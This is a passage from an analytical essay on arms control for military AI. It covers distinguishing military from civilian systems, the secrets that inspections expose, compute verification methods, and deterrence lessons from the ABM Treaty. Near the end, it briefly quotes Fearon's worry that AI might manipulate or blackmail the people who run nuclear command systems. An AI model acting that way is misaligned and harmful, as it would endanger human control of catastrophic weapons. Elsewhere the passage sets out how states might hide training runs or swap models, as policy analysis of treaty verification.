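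Military and civilian AI are harder to tell apart than military and civilian rockets were. Rivals could see missile silos from space without anyone's permission, and making a silo-based force resemble a space programme again would have taken years of construction. A change to a model's code is invisible from outside, and its owner can reverse it overnight. Governments can keep military AI distinct from civilian AI only by tying the software to something physical, such as a chip, a building or a weapon.

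### From training data to deployment

Military AI may be easier to tell apart from civilian AI at some stages of development and use than at others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines this for foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, extends Vaynman and Volpe's theory by looking separately at what goes into a model, what it can do, the system around it and how people deploy it.

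Military and civilian AI are hardest to tell apart by their inputs. Hickey rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, data as hard, and computing power as slightly easier. Satellites and sensors might detect a large training run's heat and its demand for electricity and water, but not what the model is for. Most models first learn from similar general text, so the data can reveal more once developers begin fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose. Images of missile launchers, for example, suggest a military customer. But fine-tuning takes few resources, so a state could leave it until late.

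Capabilities become harder to classify as models improve. Long-term planning is useful to both companies and military commanders, so observers can't tell from a model's planning ability which use its owner intended. Developers also discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it. They often test civilian models in public, while armed forces usually test theirs in secret.

Hickey rates hardware as the only highly distinguishable component. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system whose software could handle short- and medium-range missiles but little else. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to deploy it, because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. These limits made it believable that the United States was defending against Iran. A more general model might also predict the paths of longer-range missiles, which would make such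 a claim less believable. Even then, the system would probably need different hardware to attack anything at long range.

For AI at the deployment stage, Hickey suggests measuring how much military capability improves when civilian capability does. If a 10 per cent improvement in civilian models brought an 8 per cent improvement in military ones, the ratio would be 0.8. A ratio near 1 would mean that nearly every civilian advance was also a military one. He considered the ratio low in 2024, because models were too unreliable for most military work and armed forces had barely adopted them. The use of Claude in the Maven targeting system in 2026 suggests the ratio has since risen. But nobody could calculate it precisely without an agreed measure of military capability.

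Hickey concludes that governments should limit weapons platforms rather than models. His ratings are untested judgements, but they agree with the history of rockets and ships, where observers relied on what they could see. He also thinks AI could help observers see more by combining satellite images, infrared readings and radio signals. A state trying to hide a weapon would then have to fake all three consistently. But AI also makes fakes easier to make, and he does not claim to know which effect will be larger.

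### What each marker would show

In their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest four kinds of marker for the cartel but do not test them. Each could help to confirm that a declared system is military, but none would show that an unmarked system is civilian.

Suppose a state has 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are military. An honest government would mark all 200, but a dishonest one might mark only 100 and hide the other 100 among its civilian systems. A rival would then see 100 marked systems and 900 unmarked ones, the same as if the state were honest and had only 100 military systems. The marks therefore show the minimum number of military systems, but not how many more there are.

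Watermarks show this weakness most clearly, because a state can run a copy of the software without one. The proposal also makes watermarks compulsory for military systems and optional for civilian ones. If civilian developers may use the same mark, it does not prove that a system is military, so the cartel would have to reserve it for weapons. Hickey considers a similar idea, in which models would "identify themselves", and warns that their owners could manipulate the digital identity.

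Requiring military AI to run on special chips is more promising because inspectors can physically examine chips. Armed forces already have some reason to use different hardware in the field. According to Hickey, durability, security and reliability often matter more there than speed. But they could still use ordinary commercial chips to analyse intelligence or design weapons. The requirement would work only if military models could not run on other chips, and general models can run on ordinary ones.

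Armed forces may isolate their networks to protect secrets, but so may a bank or a laboratory, so isolation is a poor sign of military use. It also does little to stop civilian technology from entering. A trained model's parameters fit into relatively small files, so an officer could copy a commercial model onto an isolated military network without leaving any connection for an observer to find.

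Explainability rules are more useful for safety than for telling military AI from civilian AI. A hospital may want its diagnostic model to record its reasoning in readable form too, so such a record is weak evidence that a system is military or civilian. Hickey found in 2024 that methods for interpreting a model's reasoning were not reliable enough for complex, high-stakes decisions, so a readable explanation might not describe how the system reached its answer.

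### What would give a missing mark meaning

Number plates work because every car on the road must have one and police can see when a car doesn't. Marks on military AI would have to meet similar conditions. The cartel could require marks on every machine of a visible type, such as large crewless ships, and treat any unmarked one as a violation. Civilian ships would then need a civilian mark, and someone would have to check that the ships carrying it were in fact civilian.

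Random checks would help detect large-scale cheating. In the example above, 100 of the 900 unmarked systems are military. Inspectors who examined 20 of the 900 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one military system. If the state had hidden only ten, the chance would fall to about 20 per cent. These chances hold only if inspectors have a complete list of systems to choose from and can recognise a military one when they examine it. They would also have to look inside civilian systems, which could expose secrets.

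A stronger measure would make the weapon depend on the mark. A missile's computer might run only software with an approved signature, so that removing the mark would disable the missile. But the state that owns the missile could replace the computer after inspectors left. Hickey considers it difficult even to confirm which model a weapon is using, because its owner can change the software so easily. Inspectors would therefore need to be able to seal the hardware or return without warning.

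The effect of these additions would depend on the kind of AI. A guidance model in an anti-ship missile differs from a general model in a headquarters on all four of Vaynman and Volpe's attributes.

| Attribute | Missile-guidance model | General model for planning or intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Runs inside a recognisable weapon | A file on servers like those of a business |
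| Development path | Needs data on targets and tests with missiles | Shares most of its training with commercial versions |
| Deployment pattern | On warships, aircraft and launchers | In a data centre or headquarters |
| Speed of conversion | Slow, because someone must build the missile | Fast, and sometimes needs only a new instruction |

Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which has publicly acknowledged AI functions, is easy to recognise as a weapon even without a mark. A mark could still show which missiles used AI, which would matter if states later agreed to limit autonomous targeting.

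A watermark would be useful but unreliable for a general model. The same model, unchanged, could summarise shipping reports for an insurer or a navy. Hickey observes that whether such a system is military depends on who is using it, so a watermark in the software would identify one copy and leave every other copy free for military use. Dasdan's claim that military and civilian AI are inseparable is close to correct for general models.

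Markers are most useful between these cases, for drones and crewless ships that could be either civilian or military. Inspectors can count these machines, and most need a warhead, a launcher or a special sensor to become dangerous. Checking for those parts would be more reliable than checking the software, and a signed control computer could add a second obstacle. These measures would not separate military from civilian AI in general, but they would cover the missile-carrying freighter that Vaynman and Volpe worry about.

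### A trial of the markers

Governments could test the markers before building a treaty around them. One team would prepare a mixture of drones, ship-control systems and planning models, some civilian, some marked as military, and some military but disguised as civilian. It could remove watermarks, replace chips and retrain commercial models. A second team, which did not know the answers, would try to classify each system, first from outside, then by reading the marks, and finally by examining the hardware and software. Allies could run the first trial, since Hickey expects exchanges about military AI to begin among them.

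The trial's main measure would be how many disguised military systems the inspectors passed as civilian. Catching a few would prove little, but if inspectors caught all of 59 disguised systems, a government could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20 similar ones. The trial should also record how often inspectors wrongly classed civilian systems as military, how long each conversion took and how much performance the disguised systems lost. A distinguishing feature that could be removed in an hour without reducing performance would barely slow a cheat, but one that took months to remove would give rivals time to respond.

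The results should be reported separately for each kind of system, since a high average could hide complete failure on planning models. If inspectors found the disguised drones and ships but could only guess about planning models, the cartel would have reason to limit its rules to physical machines. If they could reliably identify planning models too, Dasdan's claim that military and civilian AI are inseparable would fail in the case where it now looks strongest.

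## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

Inspectors looking for hidden military AI would also see much that their hosts have good reason to conceal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind. Vaynman and Volpe proposed the AI cartel several years later.

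### Why states refuse inspectors

Rival states spend heavily on weapons when they could often negotiate the same outcome and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it wanted, and they try to explain why states rarely do so.

In their model, one state can secretly invest in a weapon, with some chance of success in each period, while another state monitors it. The monitoring state can offer concessions in return for restraint, or respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. Admitting monitors makes a secret investment easier to detect, but what they learn may also help the monitoring state in a war.

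A deal has to meet two requirements. One is transparency: monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. Without inspectors, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a secret investment, λ is the chance that the investment succeeds, and *k* is its cost. *S* is what the two states save by having a deal, *G* is how much better off a cheating state is with the new weapon than under punishment, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

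Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, *S* is 1 and *k* is 0.1. The monitoring state must then detect at least 61 per cent of attempts if *G* is 4, and at least 86 per cent if *G* is 5. The condition for a deal with inspectors has the same form, though punishment may be harsher because the monitoring state knows more.

The other requirement, security, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or out-arming its rival than by keeping the deal. If any inspection that caught more than 70 per cent of attempts would reveal that much, a deal would be possible in the first case above but not in the second.

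Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that inspectors with enough access can be almost certain to detect cheating. The assumption is reasonable for a missile factory but doubtful for software, which a state can copy to a machine that inspectors have never seen.

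The model predicts that states will agree without inspections if they can see enough from outside to check compliance. If they need inspectors, they will agree only when inspections would reveal little else. How much inspections reveal depends largely on what a state keeps near the thing it has promised to limit. Inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material at a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into warheads could take them into many military bases.

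Coe and Vaynman leave out the budget cost of monitoring because they think it is usually negligible. By contrast, Gan's model of a pause in frontier AI, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets lost. In his illustrative example, halving the cost of monitoring lets two countries sustain a pause for about 32 months instead of 19, but exposed secrets could cancel that gain.

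### Iraq, and the secrets next door

The main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. His palaces, where he lived, were big enough to hide a weapons programme. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

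The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. They give less support to Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war if inspections had been safe for Saddam. That claim assumes Washington would have left him in power once it was satisfied about his weapons, but Iraq planned to restart its programmes when sanctions ended. The case shows how easily a government can misread a refusal to admit inspectors. With AI, a state that keeps inspectors out of a data centre may be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting an intelligence programme that uses the same chips.

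Sometimes the secret a state wants to protect is a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Negotiators can also design inspections to reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept the same access to its own stealth and radar technology. It later proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides came to see the risk of exposing secrets as small, and in 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

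The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The fear of exposing secrets explains only part of that share, because the arms races had other causes too. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves and relied on their own reading of the records to judge how seriously officials took the danger. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) finds that verification in arms control tends to be more intensive where the risk is greater. It nevertheless predicts that oversight of frontier AI will remain selective, because deep access to models and training data is much harder to arrange and justify.

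### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and they might spy while there.

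Suppose that each inspection has a one-in-five chance of catching a violation, independently of the others. Three inspections have a 49 per cent chance of catching it, and seven have a 79 per cent chance. Three inspections could also reach 79 per cent if each had a 41 per cent chance of catching it, but such thorough inspections would probably reveal more secrets.

Neither government could use a calculation of this kind to determine what chance was good enough. A government that thinks one hidden test would change little may accept 49 per cent, while one that fears a decisive advantage may reject 79 per cent. Daley regards either choice as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

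Technical doubts gave opponents of a ban more arguments. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but that depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents could assume that all of these would favor the cheat, while supporters could stress how hard the deception would be.

The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so the gap between three and seven cannot explain the failure by itself. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. This fits Coe and Vaynman's prediction that states will limit only what they can watch from outside.

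### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make arms control easier, as spy satellites did during the Cold War. Daley thinks better analysis could make AI agreements harder. He imagines a deal under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Even a series of confirmations with no further detail could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and supply-chain data, and store it all to analyse again with better AI.

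A state that fears monitoring will expose its secrets will hand over less information. Its rival will then be less sure the state is complying and will ask for more access. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the first state more fearful. Better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder.

Daley's feedback loop applies only to information that a state can withhold, which excludes what satellites saw, since they could photograph Soviet missile silos without Soviet permission. Even when a state can withhold information, the outcome depends on whether better analysis improves detection faster than it increases the exposure of secrets. Suppose monitors need 60 records a month to catch cheating, and a state can safely release 70. If better analysis lets monitors manage with 40, a deal is still possible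 when the state can safely release 50, but not when it can safely release only 30. Daley does not measure either effect, so his loop is a plausible hypothesis.

His remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He accepts that this does not show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state, and he expects any design to leak some information.

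Daley also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods together before governments commit to negotiating positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted some of its methods. But its work took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

Harack (2025) is more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, because he expects early investment in verification to reduce both its cost and the risk to secrets. An article in Lawfare describes the basic method, in which one state runs an agreed program on its private data and the other sees only the result but can confirm that the right program ran on the right data. This would serve the same purpose as an ideal neutral inspector, which Coe and Vaynman also consider a possible solution. Such methods help only governments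 that already want a deal. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the first thing to explain is why adversaries negotiate at all.

### What monitors could learn

Most proposals for monitoring AI focus on the chips and data centres that supply computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registers to nuclear inspectors' accounts of uranium and plutonium, and power monitoring to their environmental sampling. The comparison is imperfect because chips, unlike highly enriched uranium, have many civilian uses.

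| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a declared site holds | Chips at hidden sites, or what any chip is doing | A country's computing capacity and its location |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how hard a site is working | The purpose of the work, or smaller hidden workloads | Work schedules and failures |
| Data-centre logs | Whether the work matches its description | Work at other sites | Models and data, unless the checks are confidential |
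| Cryptographic attestation | That a particular program or model has a stated property | Whether the owner has other programs or models | A little each time, which can add up |

Cryptographic attestation comes closest to Daley's filter. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this method to language models. The developer commits to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its design and a claimed result. The developer cannot then substitute another model or claim a result that the model does not achieve, but could still have secretly trained a second one.

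*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a system that certifies a property of a program without disclosing the code. It notes that a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones. An agreement could prevent this by setting the list of audits in advance and requiring developers to report every result.

Repeated proofs can leak more than any single one. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for auditing banks' models, estimates that ten yes-or-no checks every quarter reveal at most 40 bits of information a year, far too little to reconstruct a model. But 40 bits can distinguish about a trillion possibilities, and a military secret may be much smaller than a model, since a single bit can reveal whether a particular data centre serves the air force.

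### Proving the size of a training run

A state that promises to keep training runs below some limit has to show that its declared data centres did only the work it declared, and that it has no hidden ones large enough to matter.

Researchers have made good progress on checking declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching taps to every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps record hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of all the traffic. An auditor can later demand the original data behind some of the fingerprints and have a secure facility check it. The design does not require a chip that both sides trust. It is still a proposal, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost little more than employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

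Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how the two sides could then check the work itself. Each would supply computers that it trusts, run the declared work again and compare the results. But repeat runs do not always match exactly, so a cheat could blame any difference on the chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traced these differences to how chips round numbers, and showed that software can predict and reproduce the rounding. This result applies to running a finished model, and a similar one for large training runs would make these checks much more useful.

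Auditors would need to see only a small share of a state's records. If the state had falsified one per cent of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including a false one, even if there were millions of records. This works only if the taps cover every wire and the auditor can recognise a false record.

Power readings are a weaker check. They show roughly how hard the chips are working, but a forbidden training run and permitted commercial work may use similar amounts of electricity.

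Hidden sites are the more serious problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), monitors could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try to hide its sites, monitors could not rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips. How much this matters depends on the limit. The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

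| Limit on a training run | Time to reach it with 10,000 hidden chips | With 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9 to 10 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break the limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within days, long before anyone was likely to find it. This is why they also want to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s, since a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the limit. But the hidden site would already be more than 600 times that size, so they would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory to find it. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to check but would permit far more powerful models.

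A state could also split a training run among several sites, or improve a finished model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. Daley therefore treats the size of training runs as a useful warning sign, but one that governments will have to revise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including ways to find covert projects, but ranks them by informal judgement.

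A trial on a working data centre could settle whether monitors can check declared sites without giving away secrets. One team would run the centre and try to carry out a larger training run than it had declared. A second team would see only the agreed monitoring data and would have to report the violation before the run finished, because a warning is of little use once the state has copied the model. A third team would act as spies and use the same data, along with public information, to work out the centre's customers, schedules and bottlenecks. To measure what the monitoring gave away, the organisers would compare the third team's guesses with those of mock spies who had only public information.

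Repeating the trial each year with newer AI tools would also test Daley's feedback loop. He would be right if the spies improved faster than the monitors. Hidden sites need a separate test, in which allied governments conceal data centres of known size and their partners try to find them. If the partners regularly missed sites that could reach the limit within weeks, the limit would be too low to enforce by searching alone.

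### Proving that a system has no military use

Proving that a system has no military use is much harder, because the claim covers every copy of it and everything its owner might do with it later. A cryptographic proof can confirm which model ran on a machine, but not why someone wanted its output. Looking inside the model would not help much either. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting AI models are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

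Outsiders often cannot tell which model a company is running. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to confirm that the model a provider offered was the one evaluators had tested. A government could therefore show inspectors one version of a model and use another.

Records of what users ask a model would be more revealing, but they are among the secrets a state most wants to keep. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) suggests a partial solution in which an AI auditor runs inside a secure part of a computer, reads the private material and gives the outside party only true-or-false answers. In principle, it could report whether anyone had asked a model on a particular server to select targets.

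Washington and Beijing would have to agree on an auditing model that neither could manipulate and on a definition of military use that the model could apply. Military use would be hard to identify, because a request to plan fuel deliveries might come from an airline or an air force. The audit would also cover only the server being checked. A finished model can run on a few chips at a hidden site, and searches for such sites become unreliable below about 10,000 chips.

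Nuclear negotiators avoided a similar problem by choosing something easier to check. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that American agreements with Moscow concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads. Scientists are still developing ways to check a warhead without revealing its design. The equivalent for AI is Hickey's advice to limit weapons platforms rather than AI models.

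Another way around the problem is to limit civilian and military uses alike. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have avoided having to tell tractor factories from tank factories by banning all mechanised vehicles, but the civilian economy would have lost the vehicles' value. A cap on training computation likewise restricts both kinds of use without distinguishing between them. For general models, the new verification methods therefore help advocates of wider limits more than they help the cartel, which depends on telling civilian uses from military ones.

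States could still prove narrower claims, such as that a particular nuclear launch computer runs only approved software and has no connection to a language model. To test whether inspectors could verify this, one team would try to hide a forbidden model in a replica of the equipment or install one after the inspectors had left. The inspectors would have to detect it on a surprise return visit without learning how the launch procedure worked. If they succeeded repeatedly against skilled opponents, governments could check a rule about that type of machine. To support the broader claim, inspectors would also have to find a copy that the team had moved to an undeclared computer and put to military use, which none of these methods would let them do.

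## When does partial restraint strengthen deterrence?

Even a limit that both sides can check is worth having only if it does not make an attack more tempting. Deterrence requires strength, but a rival must also believe that it will be safe if it does not attack. A government may fear that giving up some military uses of AI will make it easier to beat, but partial restraint can reassure the rival while the state keeps the forces that would inflict losses on an attacker. Whether this works depends on which uses of AI the state gives up and which it can safely reveal.

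### What to show and what to hide

A force deters only those who know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but tells nobody in time. Announcing the machine would not have weakened it. Real governments often face a harder choice, because revealing a capability can help the enemy counter it. A method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy learns of the flaw and repairs it, whereas a tank still works after the enemy learns about it. Green and Long call capabilities that depend on secrecy in this way clandestine capabilities.

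In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would build quieter ones. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviet Union built quieter submarines, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability it had lost. The United States also could not simply have announced that ability while hiding its methods, since Green and Long expect rivals to disbelieve such claims.

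In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long conclude that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to signal a secret capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond. They suggest that governments consider both factors. East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet military command. Moscow could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited at fairly low cost, so secrecy made sense. In 1983, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. Washington had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was slow to change.

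A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, gives the example of a navy that proves it can hit ships at a certain distance but keeps the missile's technical data secret. Displays can also mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennae on deck, looked more formidable than the better American ships, which kept their missiles inside the hull. Mahnken writes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may even reveal information to make competitors waste money on defences against a weapon they only partly understand.

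Applied to AI, Green and Long's two tests give roughly the following division.

| Use of AI | What a rival could do once it knew | What a state could safely show |
|---|---|---|
| Large fleets of armed drones or crewless ships | Build defences, at some cost in time and money | Numbers and exercises |
| Target recognition in a missile | Look for ways to fool the software | Test results, but not the model or its data |
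| Finding flaws in enemy software | Repair the flaws, sometimes within days | Very little |
| Tracking submarines or mobile missiles | Add decoys, change routes or make its forces quieter | Very little |
| Planning and supply | Not much | Faster operations, though not how much AI contributed |

Vaynman and Volpe's claim that leaders gain from visibility holds for fleets and, in part, for missiles. It fails for cyber attack and for tracking hidden forces, where a leader may lose its advantage by revealing it. This is a problem for the cartel, because the American lead is in models, which help most with software and data. Ferguson thinks the United States is far behind China in drones, which a state can safely display. Visible weapons might therefore give China more leverage than they give the United States.

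### Why nuclear retaliation still matters

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the winner of the AI race could not escape nuclear deterrence. Much of the fear about losing the race assumes that it could. Following Schelling, Fearon holds that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and an economic boom driven by AI would not change that.

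To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions.

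Destroying an enemy's entire arsenal requires near-perfect reliability against each weapon. Suppose the enemy has 200 separate weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives. But the chances would not be independent if one flaw in a shared command network could disable many weapons together, which makes cyber attack more worrying than better targeting. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear command more rigorously from outside networks. He adds that any loss of command would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

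Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The other side could overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling bombs into the country. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Fearon thinks American missile defence and Washington's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to Russia's decision to develop it.

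Fearon's case is persuasive about a deliberate attack on a country with well-protected forces, but less reassuring about a crisis. He accepts that even a modest improvement in first-strike capability could start a dangerous arms race, and that each side's fear of a first strike could increase the other's. He also sets aside some extreme possibilities. If AI could manipulate or blackmail the people who run a nuclear command system, he writes, he is "not sure what could be done in that case".

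If Fearon is right, leading states can accept some restraint in AI because coming second would not leave them defenceless. His argument also supports one of the assumptions behind the cartel, that reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its adversaries. But restraint must not weaken the forces that protect states from being eliminated.

### The treaty that limited defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the clearest example of a limit designed to preserve each side's ability to retaliate. It restricted defences because each side feared the other might use them to escape retaliation. If the Soviet Union could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might strike first and hope to stop whatever the Americans had left. The United States would have to build more missiles to counter those defences, and the Soviet Union would have to do the same if the Americans built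 defences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, both sides' attempts to gain an advantage, through better defences as well as more warheads, created the instability that led them to arms control.

The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It also required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a missile shield needs powerful radars.

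Suppose 300 American warheads survived a Soviet first strike and a cap limited Moscow to 100 interceptors. If each interceptor could stop at most one warhead, at least 200 would get through. Washington could work this out without knowing the quality of Soviet software or guidance. Without the cap, it would have had to guess both how many interceptors Moscow might build and how well they would work.

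Five features of the treaty made this kind of restraint safe:

- It limited something that threatened both sides' ability to retaliate.
- It left both sides' missiles in place, so neither depended on the treaty alone for its safety.
- Each side could check the other with satellites, and the treaty forbade interfering with them.
- Breaking out would take years, because large radars and launch sites are slow to build.
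- It did not require the two countries to stop competing elsewhere.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows that verification can catch a violation early but does not guarantee a quick remedy. The radar stood deep inside the country, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. American intelligence spotted it in 1983, before it was in operation, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989 and took the radar down later.

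The treaty made the competition between the two countries safer in one respect but did not end it, and both went on fitting more warheads to their missiles. It also bound only those two states. The United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against countries outside the treaty, such as North Korea.

### Four uses of AI against the same conditions

Few limits on military AI would have all the advantages of the ABM Treaty.

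| Possible limit | Would it protect both sides' retaliation? | Could a rival see a violation? | How quickly could a cheat gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must approve every nuclear launch | Partly, by reducing the risk of accidental war | Probably not | Quickly, but the gain would be small |
| A cap on missile interceptors and radars | Yes | Yes, for large sites on the ground | Slowly |
| No cyber attacks on nuclear command | Yes | Often only after the damage | Within days |
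| A cap on armed drones | Only for drones that hunt nuclear forces | Partly | Within weeks or months |

The United States and China have endorsed in principle a rule that people must approve nuclear launches. Rivals could hardly check compliance, but most states would gain little by breaking the rule. The exception is a state that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they gave an order. It may want automatic retaliation, in which case a promise to keep people in charge would weaken its deterrent. Such a state could reduce its need for automation by making its leaders and communications harder to destroy.

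**Missile defence** comes closest to the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. AI may help a defence tell real warheads from decoys, but a cap on interceptors would still limit how many warheads it could stop, and nobody would have to inspect the software. The obstacle is political, because the United States has chosen to expand its defences through Golden Dome, a plan announced in 2025 that includes interceptors in space.

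A promise not to launch cyber attacks on nuclear command systems would protect both sides, but neither could verify it. A government that finds foreign code in its command network may be unable to tell spying from preparation for war. The rival can't prove its restraint by revealing its cyber weapons, because that would make them useless. States would do better to isolate their own systems, which protects them whether or not the rival keeps its promise. A promise could still help by giving a government grounds to treat any intrusion as serious.

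Most armed drones do not threaten a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a cap on them would lack the ABM Treaty's main benefit and could even do harm. Fearon expects AI in conventional war to favour the defender, because an attacker has to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. If he is right, a limit on small drones would weaken the defender more than the attacker. A ban on drones built to follow missile submarines would make more sense, although they may look much like drones that survey the seabed.

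### When fear of losing leads to attack

Nuclear deterrence discourages invasion, but it may not stop a state from trying to wreck a rival's AI programme. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, focuses on this danger in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A state that expects to lose the race badly might attack data centres, chip factories, power supplies or even researchers before it is too late. The danger depends more on what its leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do. Even if Fearon is right that AI would not enable anyone to win a nuclear war, leaders who believe otherwise might still attack.

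Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks, which conflict with one another. A state can hide, harden or duplicate its programme to make an attack unlikely to succeed. This is expensive, and an attacker will look for whatever remains exposed. Low odds of success may not deter attacks that cost almost nothing to try, such as many cyber attacks.

A state can also threaten punishment. That should work against a large missile strike, which the United States could trace and might answer with great force. It works less well against quiet sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish or may not think the damage worth a war. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not be enough either, because a country that is behind might accept the loss of its own weaker programme to stop the leader's.

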